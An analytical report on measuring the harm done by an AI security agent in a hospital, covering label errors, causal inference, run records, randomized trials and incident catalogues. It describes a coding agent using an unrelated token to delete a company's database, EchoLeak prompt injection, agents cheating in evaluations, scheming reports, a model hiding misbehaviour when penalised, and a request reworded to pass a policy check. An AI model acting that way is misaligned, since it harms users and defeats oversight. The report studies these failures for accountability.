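Suppose the hospital will tolerate ten false alarms a day, or one per 100,000 harmless sessions. Its labels wrongly mark one harmless session in 1,000 as an attack. That sounds accurate, but it produces about 1,000 wrong attack labels a day alongside the ten right ones. If $b$ is the base rate and $e$ the share of harmless sessions with a wrong attack label, and if the labels include every real attack, the share of attack labels that are right is approximately

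$$\frac{b}{b+e}=\frac{0.00001}{0.00001+0.001}\approx 1\%.$$

A perfect detector would flag only the ten real attacks and so appear to miss 99% of the events labelled as attacks. A detector that reproduced the labels exactly would get a perfect score but raise 100 times as many false alarms as the hospital can tolerate. Nobody could therefore use these labels to check whether a detector meets the limit. Even if the label error fell to the tolerated rate of one in 100,000, half of the attack labels would still be wrong.

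Randomly scattered labelling errors often do little harm to a detector's training, because they contain no pattern for it to learn. But labelling errors usually follow a pattern. For example, a signature that wrongly flags backup software as data theft will do so every night, and a detector trained on those labels can learn the same error.

Rechecking the 1,010 sessions marked as attacks each day would remove most of the wrong attack labels, but it would not find any attack among the million sessions marked as normal. At ten minutes per session, the work would take about 168 hours a day, or the full working day of 21 analysts.

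### Old warnings and later audits

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why machine learning had succeeded in areas such as product recommendation but was rarely used in practice to detect network attacks. They argued that learning programs are better at recognising things similar to what they have seen before than at finding something new. Errors also have far more serious consequences than a bad book recommendation, and normal traffic varies enormously. When a detector does find something unusual, an analyst still has to work out whether it is harmful. There was also hardly any good public data, because network traffic can reveal an organisation's secrets. They thought machine learning could still be useful, and advised researchers to apply it to narrow, well-understood tasks.

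Seven years later, *Unified Host and Network Data Set* (Turcotte, Kent and Hash, 2017) still called the lack of data from working networks a critical deficiency.

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp and colleagues described ten common pitfalls in how researchers use data and found at least three in each of the 30 papers they examined. The pitfalls include inaccurate labels, unrepresentative samples, accidental patterns that give the answer away, and "data snooping", which means training on information that would not be available in real use.

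The audits of CICIDS2017 found bad labels and accidental patterns. Larroche found data snooping in work on the Los Alamos data, where some researchers had removed users whom the red team had not compromised. This reduces false alarms, but a hospital can't do it because it doesn't know in advance which accounts an intruder has taken over. When he re-evaluated three widely cited detectors under more realistic rules, the results differed significantly from the published ones.

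Scarce attack data sometimes leads researchers to train a detector on the same examples they use to test it. Teuwen and colleagues obtained 24.5 million alerts from a working security centre, covering about five weeks, and none belonged to an incident. They replayed ten recorded attacks into the system, which added 616 alerts. These all fell in the part of the data reserved for testing, so the researchers copied some into the training part. They acknowledged that this was snooping and could inflate the detector's scores. The copying was defensible because they only wanted to compare versions of the same data, but the scores don't show how well the detector would work at a hospital.

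### Getting more labels

When labels are scarce, one option is to label a few cases and use a program to infer the rest. Hallaji and colleagues tested 13 such methods on attacks that flood a service with traffic. With one attack for every 10 normal cases, the average F1 score was about 0.96. At one in 1,000, it was about 0.51, and several methods were stuck at 0.50. The hospital's attacks are a hundred times rarer than that, so it will need more labels, though every way of getting them favours some attacks over others.

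**Choosing cases for expert review.** Analysts learn most per hour from cases that a detector flags as suspicious or can't classify clearly. But if they review only those cases, they miss the attacks that the detector classifies as harmless. A purely random sample isn't much use either, because 1,000 of the hospital's sessions would have only about a 1% chance of including an attack.

A compromise is to sample from the cases just below the alarm threshold and record the chance each had of being chosen. Suppose there are 20,000 such cases a day and analysts check 200 at random. If they find two attacks in 100 days, each represents about 100 attacks, which suggests that about 200 were missed in that period. An estimate based on two attacks is rough, but it does show that the bias exists.

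**Red-team exercises.** A red team can supply attacks that the hospital has never suffered, and it knows what it did if it keeps good records. However, its attacks reflect the habits of a few people, who may work office hours and reuse the same tools. A detector that has learned those habits may do well on one team's attacks and badly on another's. The hospital can also test for this bias by hiding the source computer's identity from the detector and checking whether its performance drops sharply. Repeating the exercise with a new team is better than having the first team generate thousands more events.

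**Decoy systems.** The hospital could set up a fake file server that no employee has any reason to use. Almost any contact with it is suspicious, so labelling takes little work and there are few false alarms apart from the odd technician or network scanner. But a decoy mainly attracts automated attacks and careless intruders, while skilled intruders may recognise and avoid it. Nobody does real work on it, so it also can't supply realistic examples of normal activity. The hospital would see the bias if its decoys recorded mostly password guessing while investigations of real incidents kept finding that intruders had used valid stolen accounts.

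The security company WitFoo has published 1.96 million labelled events from the live networks of several organisations. A later release has 100 million records from two months of 2024, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The data comes from one company's customers, whose systems and attackers may differ from those of hospitals.

Removing sensitive details also limits what researchers can check. Los Alamos withheld everything that would link its data to outside networks, so a researcher can't tell whether a login came from a suspicious foreign address. To see whether shared labels suit a hospital, an analyst can train a detector on every organisation but one and test it on the one left out. If it does much worse there than on the others, it has learned patterns specific to the organisations it was trained on.

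**Labelling by language models.** *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cisco system for detecting attacks on AI language models. Software labels prompts automatically, and people keep reviewing the results for "label drift", where the automatic labels start to diverge from human judgement. Prompts are easier to label than login sessions, however, because a reader can often see the attack in the text itself, while whether a login is malicious may depend on what happened earlier on another machine.

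A language model may also be too quick to label a session normal when there is a possible innocent explanation, and an attacker can write text into a log, for example in a file name, to influence the model's label. Experts can detect both problems by labelling a random sample, including many sessions the model called normal, without seeing its answers. Adding a second model is a weaker check because both models may make the same mistakes. If ten of a day's one million sessions are attacks, a model that wrongly flags one harmless session in 10,000 would produce about 100 false attack labels that day. For now, language models are better suited to sorting cases for analysts than to labelling the whole log alone.

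## Recording an agent's actions and measuring the harm they add

The hospital couldn't tell whether its defender's isolations did more good than harm, even if every attack were perfectly labelled. It would also need to know what happened on the wards after each isolation, which better records can capture, and what would have happened without it, which the hospital has to estimate.

### One outcome is always missing

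If $Y$ is the harm that follows a decision, measured in dollars, hours of lost service or late doses, the added harm of an action is

$$\Delta = Y(\text{action}) - Y(\text{no action}).$$

A positive value means the action made things worse, and a negative value means it prevented more harm than it caused.

The defender isolates a ward computer. A nurse has to walk to another ward to read a drug chart, which costs the hospital 500 dollars in lost time, and no attack follows. If an intruder was about to do 50,000 dollars of damage from that computer, the added harm is −49,500 dollars. If there was no intruder, it is +500 dollars. Hospital staff observe the same events in both cases. A forensic examination may reveal whether an intruder was there, but not what the intruder would have done next.

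Nobody can observe the outcome of the same case both with and without an action. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways around it. One is to assume that two situations are alike, as when someone flicks a light switch and credits the switch with the change. That assumption fails if the light was already flickering by itself. The other is to estimate the average effect over many cases, some with the action and some without, instead of the effect in a single case.

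The decision to keep the defender switched on depends on the average harm it adds. If $p$ is again the probability of an attacker, $L$ the harm that isolation would prevent and $C$ the harm that isolation does, the expected added harm is $C - pL$, which is negative exactly when isolation is worthwhile. But the average can't show whether a particular isolation harmed a particular patient.

"No action" also needs a precise definition. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) recommends measuring harm against a specific default action or policy, such as standard clinical practice in a medical negligence case. Without a defender, an analyst at the hospital would probably look at the alarm within an hour or so. If she would have limited the damage to 10,000 dollars, the isolation's added harm is −9,500 dollars, instead of the −49,500 dollars based on the assumption that nobody ever responds. A vendor has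 a reason to prefer the more flattering baseline, so anyone publishing a figure should state which baseline they used.

A hospital-wide total can also hide who was harmed. According to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), an action does no strict harm to someone for whom the alternative would have been even worse. By that standard, an isolation that delayed a patient's dose may be excusable if the attack would have delayed it longer, but not if the attack would only have hit the booking office, even though the hospital as a whole was better off.

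### Why isolated machines look worse off

Comparing machines that the defender isolated with machines that it left alone is misleading, because a defender acts when danger looks high. In the following invented example, isolation halves the chance of damage for both dangerous and mild alarms.

| | Isolated | Of these, damaged | Not isolated | Of these, damaged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous alarms | 900 | 180 (20%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
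| Mild alarms | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 36 (4%) |
| All alarms | 1,000 | 182 (18.2%) | 1,000 | 76 (7.6%) |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that isolation more than doubles the damage.

Medical researchers call this confounding by indication. In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated how badly it can distort a study. The simulated treatment cut a typical intensive-care patient's risk of death from 35% to 24%, an odds ratio of 0.6. When doctors gave it about twice as often to the patients at highest risk as to those at low risk, an unadjusted comparison found no effect. When they gave it more than five times as often, the measured odds ratio was 1.6, so the treatment appeared to increase the risk of death.

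Collecting more data of the same kind made false findings more common. When the treatment had no effect and the measure of illness was mediocre, about half of the simulated studies of 1,000 patients wrongly found significant harm, even with the milder confounding. In studies of 10,000 patients, that share quickly rose to 100% as the measure became less accurate. A hospital with records of 40,000 isolations could therefore reach a wrong conclusion with great confidence.

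A guideline for drug studies, *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, notes that this bias has a reputation for being "intractable", partly because the doctor's expectation exists only in her mind. A software defender should be easier to study in this respect, because it computes a score before it acts and the hospital can store that score. This helps only if the record also includes everything else that influenced the decision, such as an analyst's override based on information the defender lacked.

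### Harms that nobody reports

Even the outcome that did occur is hard to observe when the harm is small. If each isolation takes up 12 minutes of staff time, nobody files an incident report, but 2,000 isolations a year add up to 400 hours.

Other harms appear too late for anyone to connect them with the defender. A technician who reconnects a ward computer might add a permanent firewall exception so that the ward won't lose the machine again. If an intruder uses that exception five months later, investigators will blame the intruder and perhaps the technician. Nurses who have twice lost access to drug charts may start leaving a spare computer logged in under a shared account, which makes a later theft easier on a machine the defender never touched. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, treats the unit of harm as "a *sequence*, not a single action"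 for this kind of reason. A log that ends when the isolation ends will omit most of the sequence.

The hospital has to look for such harms rather than rely on incident reports. It could pick 100 isolations a year at random, ask the ward about each one the next day, and check again after one month and six months for changed settings and new habits. If 20 of the 100 had delayed a patient's care, the estimate for the whole year would be 400 delays, with a 95% interval of roughly 270 to 580. It would also help to give every isolation a reference number and require technicians to quote it when they change a setting afterwards.

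### What a run record has to hold

A run record is the stored log of an agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and their results. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write that an agent may cause harm because of the system's design, the circumstances of its use, or an error during the run, such as overlooking an input. To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools.

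Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories described the flaw but left out the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two failures could require different fixes.

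Measuring the harm an agent added takes more information than explaining an incident, because it also requires knowing the alternatives to the agent's action and the consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log outcomes and rejected plans as well as actions. A complete record of one isolation at the hospital would look something like this.

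| Part of the record | Contents for the isolated ward computer | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Alarms, instructions, reasoning, commands and their times | Why did the defender act? |
| System documentation and access | Model version, threshold, settings, recent changes, a way to rerun the system | Did an update cause the error, and does it recur? |
| Tool information | Version and permissions of the isolation tool, errors it returned | Did the tool do what the defender ordered? |
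| Rejected options | "Block one connection", "ask an analyst", with their scores | Would a milder action have been enough? |
| State before and after | Users logged in, open drug charts, planned maintenance, firewall rules | What did the isolation interrupt or leave changed? |
| Later outcomes | Time to reconnect, late doses, forensic findings, follow-up visits | How much harm followed? |

The state before an action can reverse the judgment of whether the action was right. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) works through a scenario in which a defender sees many files being renamed at once on an important server, takes this for ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming was part of an approved data migration, and the isolation disrupts a service that customers use. Anyone who read only the server's log would think the defender had acted sensibly, because they would not have seen the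 migration schedule, which isn't security data.

A long log can still lack a field needed to check whether an agent followed a rule. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a log that records a database call but neither the query nor the data it returned. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule. Suppose the hospital requires a senior nurse's approval before the defender isolates a ward computer. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the defender ever asked, even if it has 40,000 entries that look complete. Logs also often omit retries. If a policy check blocks the defender's first request and a reworded one succeeds, the final entry is the same as if the first had succeeded.

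Keeping good records need not slow an agent much. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before execution and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that without tamper-evidence, an intruder who takes over a defender could delete the proof. For the most consequential actions, Kang and colleagues recommend sending records through a one-way channel to a store that the defender can't rewrite.

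### Obstacles to keeping such records

Storage is a problem mainly for cases in which the defender did nothing. If a full record takes 50 megabytes, a year of isolations needs 100 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk, but all one million daily sessions would need 50 terabytes a day. The hospital could keep full records of isolations and of alarms just below the threshold, plus a random sample of the rest. If it kept only the isolations, it would have nothing to compare them with.

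Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing. With a 30-day limit, the record of an isolation would be deleted long before anyone exploited the firewall exception it led to. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that developers extend when an investigation needs it, and longer storage where harm is more likely or could be more severe.

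Privacy rules conflict with the need for detailed records. Redacting names and treatments from a record of a ward's screen protects the patients but may remove the detail that shows whose dose was late. As a compromise, hospital staff could read the full record on site and release only the label they assign.

Vendors and hospitals both have reasons to keep their records secret. A vendor may refuse to reveal its prompts and thresholds because competitors and attackers could use them. A hospital that carefully documents a late dose may be creating evidence for a lawsuit against itself. Ezell and colleagues also found no secure, dedicated system through which organisations could share such records. Catalogues of agent incidents that draw on news reports can't fill this gap.

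**Reasoning traces**, the text in which a language model works towards its decision, may be missing or wrong. A defender built on a simple classifier produces none, and a vendor may withhold the ones it has. Where a trace exists, it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues also cite an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the misbehaviour. Treating a trace as a hypothesis is safer. If the trace gives a network scan as the reason for isolating a machine, the hospital can rerun the decision without the scan in the input. If the defender still isolates the machine, the scan wasn't necessary to the decision. This test requires the same version of the defender with the same settings, which is one reason to keep both.

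### Estimating the outcome that didn't happen

The safest way to start is shadow mode, in which the defender recommends isolations but doesn't carry them out. Medical researchers call this a silent trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and later compared them with the actual lengths of stay.

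Running a defender in shadow mode shows what happens without isolation in every case where the defender would have isolated a machine. If no attack followed 300 of 1,000 recommended isolations, those 300 would have caused only disruption. But the hospital can't observe what isolation would have done. It can check who was using each machine and guess at the disruption, but it won't see the workarounds that staff would adopt only after losing machines.

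Silent trials do find faults. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions one in which a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants performed worse, partly because the new patients differed in age from those in its training data. But *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (Adelaide University, 2026) reports that a review led by researchers in Adelaide found huge variation in how such trials are run and what they measure, so a vendor's statement that its product has passed one means little by itself.

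Some products offer a stage between shadow mode and full autonomy. Darktrace's *Stop the clock*, a vendor's account of its own system, describes a starter mode in which the security team must approve each action. This produces real isolations to study, but staff will approve isolation in the cases that look most dangerous, so comparing approved with rejected isolations brings back the confounding.

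Researchers can compare an attack's effects with and without a defence by replaying the attack in a copy of the network. In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) built emulated office networks with real firewall and router software. They ran a scripted attack, applied a defence that language-model agents had proposed, and ran the same attack again. Of 583 proposed defences, 46.7% stopped at least some of the attack's steps and left basic connections working. About 12% broke at least one of two connection tests, which gives a rough idea of how often a plausible defence causes a fault.

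Many of the failures would have looked fine in a log of commands. Only 5.8% of 139 attempts to filter traffic at network devices succeeded. The commands were usually valid, but the rule sat at the wrong point in the network or came after another rule that had already let the traffic through. This is a strong reason to record the state after an action as well as the command.

Replay relies on Holland's assumption that two situations are alike, in this case the copy and the real network. Frydman and colleagues tested connections with one message to an internal machine and one web request, so a defence that made a drug chart unbearably slow would have passed. Their attacker also followed a fixed script, so any change in the result must come from the defence. But a real intruder who loses one machine may try another, in which case replay will overstate how much harm the defence prevents.

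Reweighting uses decisions that the defender has already made in real service. Let $A_i$ be 1 if the defender isolated machine $i$ and 0 if it didn't, $e_i$ the probability that it would isolate a machine in that situation, and $Y_i$ the harm that followed. With $n$ cases, the average added harm is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{A_iY_i}{e_i}-\frac{(1-A_i)Y_i}{1-e_i}\right].$$

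In the earlier example, the defender isolated 90% of machines with dangerous alarms and 10% of those with mild ones. Each damaged machine is therefore weighted by one divided by the probability of the treatment it received, which gives 1/0.9 or 1/0.1. The estimated damage is 180/0.9 + 2/0.1 = 220 of the 2,000 machines if all are isolated, and 40/0.1 + 36/0.9 = 440 if none are. This gives the correct result that isolation halves the damage, from 22% to 11%.

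Drug researchers call $e_i$ the propensity score and usually have to estimate it from patients' characteristics. A defender could log its exact value. But the method requires every action to have had some chance of being taken. Most defenders isolate everything above a threshold and nothing below it, so $e_i$ is always 1 or 0, and one of the terms divides by zero. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 are almost as bad. If the defender isolates 99% of machines in some situation, each machine it leaves alone has to stand for 100, and a single unusual case can reverse the result. Joshi and colleagues favour more use of such methods in medicine but warn that the methods' assumptions may not hold in practice.

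The hospital can create the missing variation by introducing the defender in stages. It could switch the defender on in a few wards each month, in random order, and compare them with the wards still waiting. Comparing wards within the same month prevents a seasonal rise in attacks from distorting the result. This design can also detect workarounds, because staff on a ward work with the defender for months. However, 20 wards give much less information than 2,000 separate alarms. The wards also share a network, so stopping an attack in one protects the others and makes the defender look less useful than it is.

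Randomly assigning individual alarms gives the cleanest comparison. When the defender is unsure whether a machine is under attack, a random number decides whether it isolates the machine at once or waits for a person. The two groups of alarms are equally dangerous on average. Such a trial can't detect workarounds, because the same nurses experience both policies. Outcome trials are rare even in medicine. Only 3 of 1,357 AI devices that the US regulator had authorised had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

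### How large a trial has to be

Suppose the hospital randomises a full year's isolations. It isolates 1,000 machines immediately and delays isolating the other 1,000 until an analyst has checked the alarm. An outage means that a ward loses a service it needs. There are 12 outages in the immediate group (1.2%) and 7 in the delayed group (0.7%).

The analyst will decide that some of the delayed machines don't need isolating. They still belong in the delayed group, because removing them would leave only the more dangerous cases and ruin the comparison.

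The difference is 0.5 percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.012\times0.988}{1000}+\frac{0.007\times0.993}{1000}}\approx0.0043.$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.35 to 1.35 percentage points. At 2,000 isolations a year, acting immediately might therefore cause anywhere from 7 fewer outages than waiting to 27 more. The trial hasn't shown that waiting is safer or that the two policies are equally safe.

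A trial of this size was never likely to settle the matter. If the true rates were 1.2% and 0.7%, it would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. To raise that chance to 80%, the conventional target, each group needs

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.012\times0.988+0.007\times0.993)}{0.005^2}\approx5{,}900$$

cases. The total of 11,800 is about six years of the hospital's isolations. If the hospital randomised only low-confidence alarms, and these made up a fifth of the total, it would need 30 years. By then, both the attacks and the defender would have changed beyond recognition.

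Six hospital groups of the same size could finish in one year if they used the same defender and the same definition of an outage. Measuring a more common harm would help even more. If 12% of immediate isolations and 7% of delayed ones held up a patient's care by at least ten minutes, about 540 isolations of each kind would be enough, and one hospital group could collect them in just over six months, so the follow-up visits to wards are worthwhile. A ten-minute delay is less serious than an outage, though, and the hospital would have to assume that a policy that reduces such delays also reduces outages.

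The trial also has to count the harm that waiting allows. If an outage costs 5,000 dollars, five fewer outages save 25,000 dollars, but a single attack that spreads during the wait and does 50,000 dollars of damage would cost twice that. The trial is too short to measure the rate of serious intrusions. If they happen once every 20 years on average, even a six-year trial would probably record none, which would support only an upper bound on their rate.

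### Whether it is right to withhold an action

Under random assignment, the hospital will sometimes leave a machine connected when its defender would have cut it off. This is easiest to justify when nobody knows which choice is better. For an intensive-care computer with $L$ at 50,000 dollars and $C$ at 20,000, the break-even probability of an attack was 40%. At 38%, isolation would cost an expected 1,000 dollars more than it saved, so choosing at random risks little. At 90%, leaving the machine connected would cost an expected 25,000 dollars more than isolating it. A trial should therefore stay near the break-even point, even though its result will then provide little evidence about clear-cut attacks.

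A weakness of this argument is that $C$ is one of the things the trial is supposed to find out. If the hospital has badly underestimated it, cases that look balanced may not be. Money is also a poor measure of what a patient in intensive care might lose. It makes sense to start with office computers, where both kinds of mistake do little harm, and to add wards only after the first results.

A security manager could reasonably call it irresponsible to hold back a defence if there were evidence that it works in these doubtful cases. Without such evidence, switching it on everywhere is also an experiment on patients, but without a comparison group.

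Patients can't give consent in the seconds before an isolation, so others have to protect their interests. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says researchers in the United States should expect an ethics board to review even a silent trial, usually by an expedited procedure. A trial that changes what happens on wards should get at least that much scrutiny. The hospital should tell staff about the trial in advance, let a nurse reverse an isolation immediately, and appoint an independent reviewer who examines the results at fixed intervals and can stop the trial.

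The delayed group needs extra protection because an attack on one machine can spread and affect patients whose wards aren't in the trial. The hospital can cap the number of machines waiting at any moment and limit each wait to a few minutes. If a second warning sign appears on a waiting machine, the defender should isolate the machine immediately, and analysts should still count it in the delayed group.

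## Using the existing records of harm by AI agents

A trial of the hospital's defender could take six years, so its managers might first look at harm that AI agents have already done elsewhere. There was little record of such harm in 2023, when Ligo, Kott, Dozier and Linkov wrote that labelled data on it probably did not exist. Several catalogues now list incidents involving AI agents, mostly coding assistants and other programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through tools. The managers can use these catalogues to learn how agents go wrong, but not to estimate how often they do.

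### Five catalogues

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) present the catalogue closest to the hospital's needs in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged duplicates to reduce 602 candidates to 487 records. A record can cover one accident, a whole criminal campaign, or a flaw that nobody has exploited. They count harm as realised only if a real party suffered it, so they class EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

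METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much smaller collection. By June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had collected 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own evaluations, where its staff found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the most interesting ones. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports about its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the other two privately. Anthropic's large share is probably due more to how much it publishes than to how its models behave.

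In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for agents that covertly pursue goals their users or developers don't share. They collected 3,391,950 posts from X that matched certain keywords and contained an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420. A stronger model scored those for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, and 895 got at least 5 points out of 9. After merging reports of the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents from five months, 516 of which scored only 5. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the model's scores matched their consensus slightly better than the experts' ratings had matched each other. But the researchers had picked that model as the best of nine on the same 52 posts, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new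 ones.

The two best-known collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's, cover all kinds of AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each gathers incidents. Volunteers send the AI Incident Database mostly news articles, which human editors sort into incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, uses software to group news articles about the same event and a language model to classify them. The software compares articles only within a four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later can be recorded as a second incident.

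| Catalogue | What one entry is | Size in 2026 | Main source | Main bias |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, a campaign or a flaw | 487 | Public disclosures | Favours what security researchers publish |
| METR | An agent's deliberate act against its user's intention | 44 | Own tests and developers' reports | Favours striking cases and open developers |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | A suspected case of scheming or related behaviour | 698 | Posts on X | Favours users who post screenshots |
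| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm | 1,460 | News that volunteers submit | Favours dramatic events reported in English |
| OECD monitor | A cluster of news articles | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Automated news search | As above, with more duplicates |

An ordinary mistake by the hospital's defender would fall outside most of these records. METR looks for deliberate acts, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their model to give a lower score to anything that might be a mundane error. Kumar and colleagues cover generative systems and physical machines such as self-driving cars, so a defender that runs on a conventional classifier and a few rules wouldn't qualify. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor could include the mistake, but someone would first have to write about an incident as small as a ward losing a computer for an afternoon.

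### Why none of them gives a failure rate

None of the catalogues records how much agents were used, so they can't give a failure rate. Dividing 698 incidents by 183,420 posts gives 0.4%, but this isn't a failure rate either, because the posts are complaints and curiosities that a language model had already selected, and people rarely post about agents that complete routine tasks correctly.

The Agent Incident Registry has 336 records in which a generative system acted, and somebody suffered harm in 81 of them (24%). Kumar and colleagues use their figures for the whole catalogue to show that this share depends mostly on how the events became public.

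| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw or threat disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

The share of records with realised harm, 24% overall, would fall if researchers published another hundred demonstrations, even if no agent had become safer. The largest source, an independent research website, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Without those records, the share rises to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it rises to 40%, or 67 of 166, because the 170 records removed include only 14 cases of realised harm. Neither 24% nor 40% measures how often agents cause harm, because the records leave out the millions of uneventful runs that nobody disclosed.

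The usual statistical interval, 20% to 29%, does not reflect this problem because it treats the 336 records as independent. When Kumar and colleagues resampled whole sources instead, the interval widened to 15% to 38%, and even that applies only to the catalogue.

The data can't show whether requiring a person's approval before a defender acts would help. Harm occurred in 8% of the records where a person had to approve the agent's actions and in 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous. But 23 of the 25 records with approval were disclosed flaws or demonstrations, which almost never involve harm, while more than half of the fully autonomous ones were real attacks or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the groups in the full catalogue to give them the same mix of disclosures, the shares became 41% with approval and 45% with full autonomy. The reweighted figure for approval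 depends on one or two records in each of the classes where harm is common.

One curator assigned the labels, and a second person checked all 487 records with those labels in view, so nobody knows how often two people labeling the records separately would agree. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

Trends are also hard to interpret. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in their first month and 319 in their last, 4.9 times as many. The number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion of scheming doesn't fully explain the rise in incidents. Increased use of agents could still explain it.

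### Separating reporting, exposure and harm

Mengesha and colleagues build their framework around this ambiguity. If $r$ is the share of harmful events that get recorded, $E$ the exposure and $h$ the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, the number of recorded incidents is

$$N = r\,E\,h.$$

A 4.9-fold rise in $N$ could mean that agents had become 4.9 times as harmful. The same rise would occur if people used agents three times as much and posted about 1.6 times as large a share of the failures.

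To separate the factors, an analyst first writes down a question of the form "Among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many suffer this event per year?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods from the best evidence available, which may be a direct count, a combination of partial sources, or a range from experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst stops and reports that nobody can currently estimate the quantity. Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a finding because it identifies the data that somebody needs to collect.

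Self-driving cars show what the method can do with good data. Crashes reported to the American road-safety regulator almost doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated distance driven more than tripled, from 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

The method yields no result for data breaches caused by AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. In reports by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 while those in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in who contributed data. No source recorded which breaches involved AI. Exposure is also unknown, because attackers don't disclose failed attempts.

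Comparing two periods cancels out under-reporting only if $r$ stays the same, which is unlikely while journalists and users are becoming more interested in agents' mistakes. The framework can also express a result as probabilities, but these depend on the analyst's guesses about how uncertain each estimate is.

The hospital has more to work with than users of public catalogues, who know $N$ and have to guess everything else. It knows that its defender isolates 2,000 machines a year. It doesn't know $h$, but the follow-up visits to a random sample of wards would provide an estimate.

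### One deletion in several catalogues

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the system when it ran into a problem with a password or key. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds. It also removed the backups on the volume, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

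OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports a 30-hour outage with "significant data loss". The text is AI-generated, and both the length of the outage and the data loss are doubtful. Crane wrote his post a little over 30 hours after the deletion. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps, and Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. The outage itself may therefore have been shorter than 30 hours.

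Railway then recovered the database, and its employee Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was running again with all its data. Railway kept separate off-site copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) also reports that the data came back "apparently in full". The OECD entry doesn't mention the recovery. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* mentions that Railway helped with it but gives no estimate of the loss.

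Even the date differs among the three press reports behind that entry. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives it as Friday 25 April, but 25 April was a Saturday that year.

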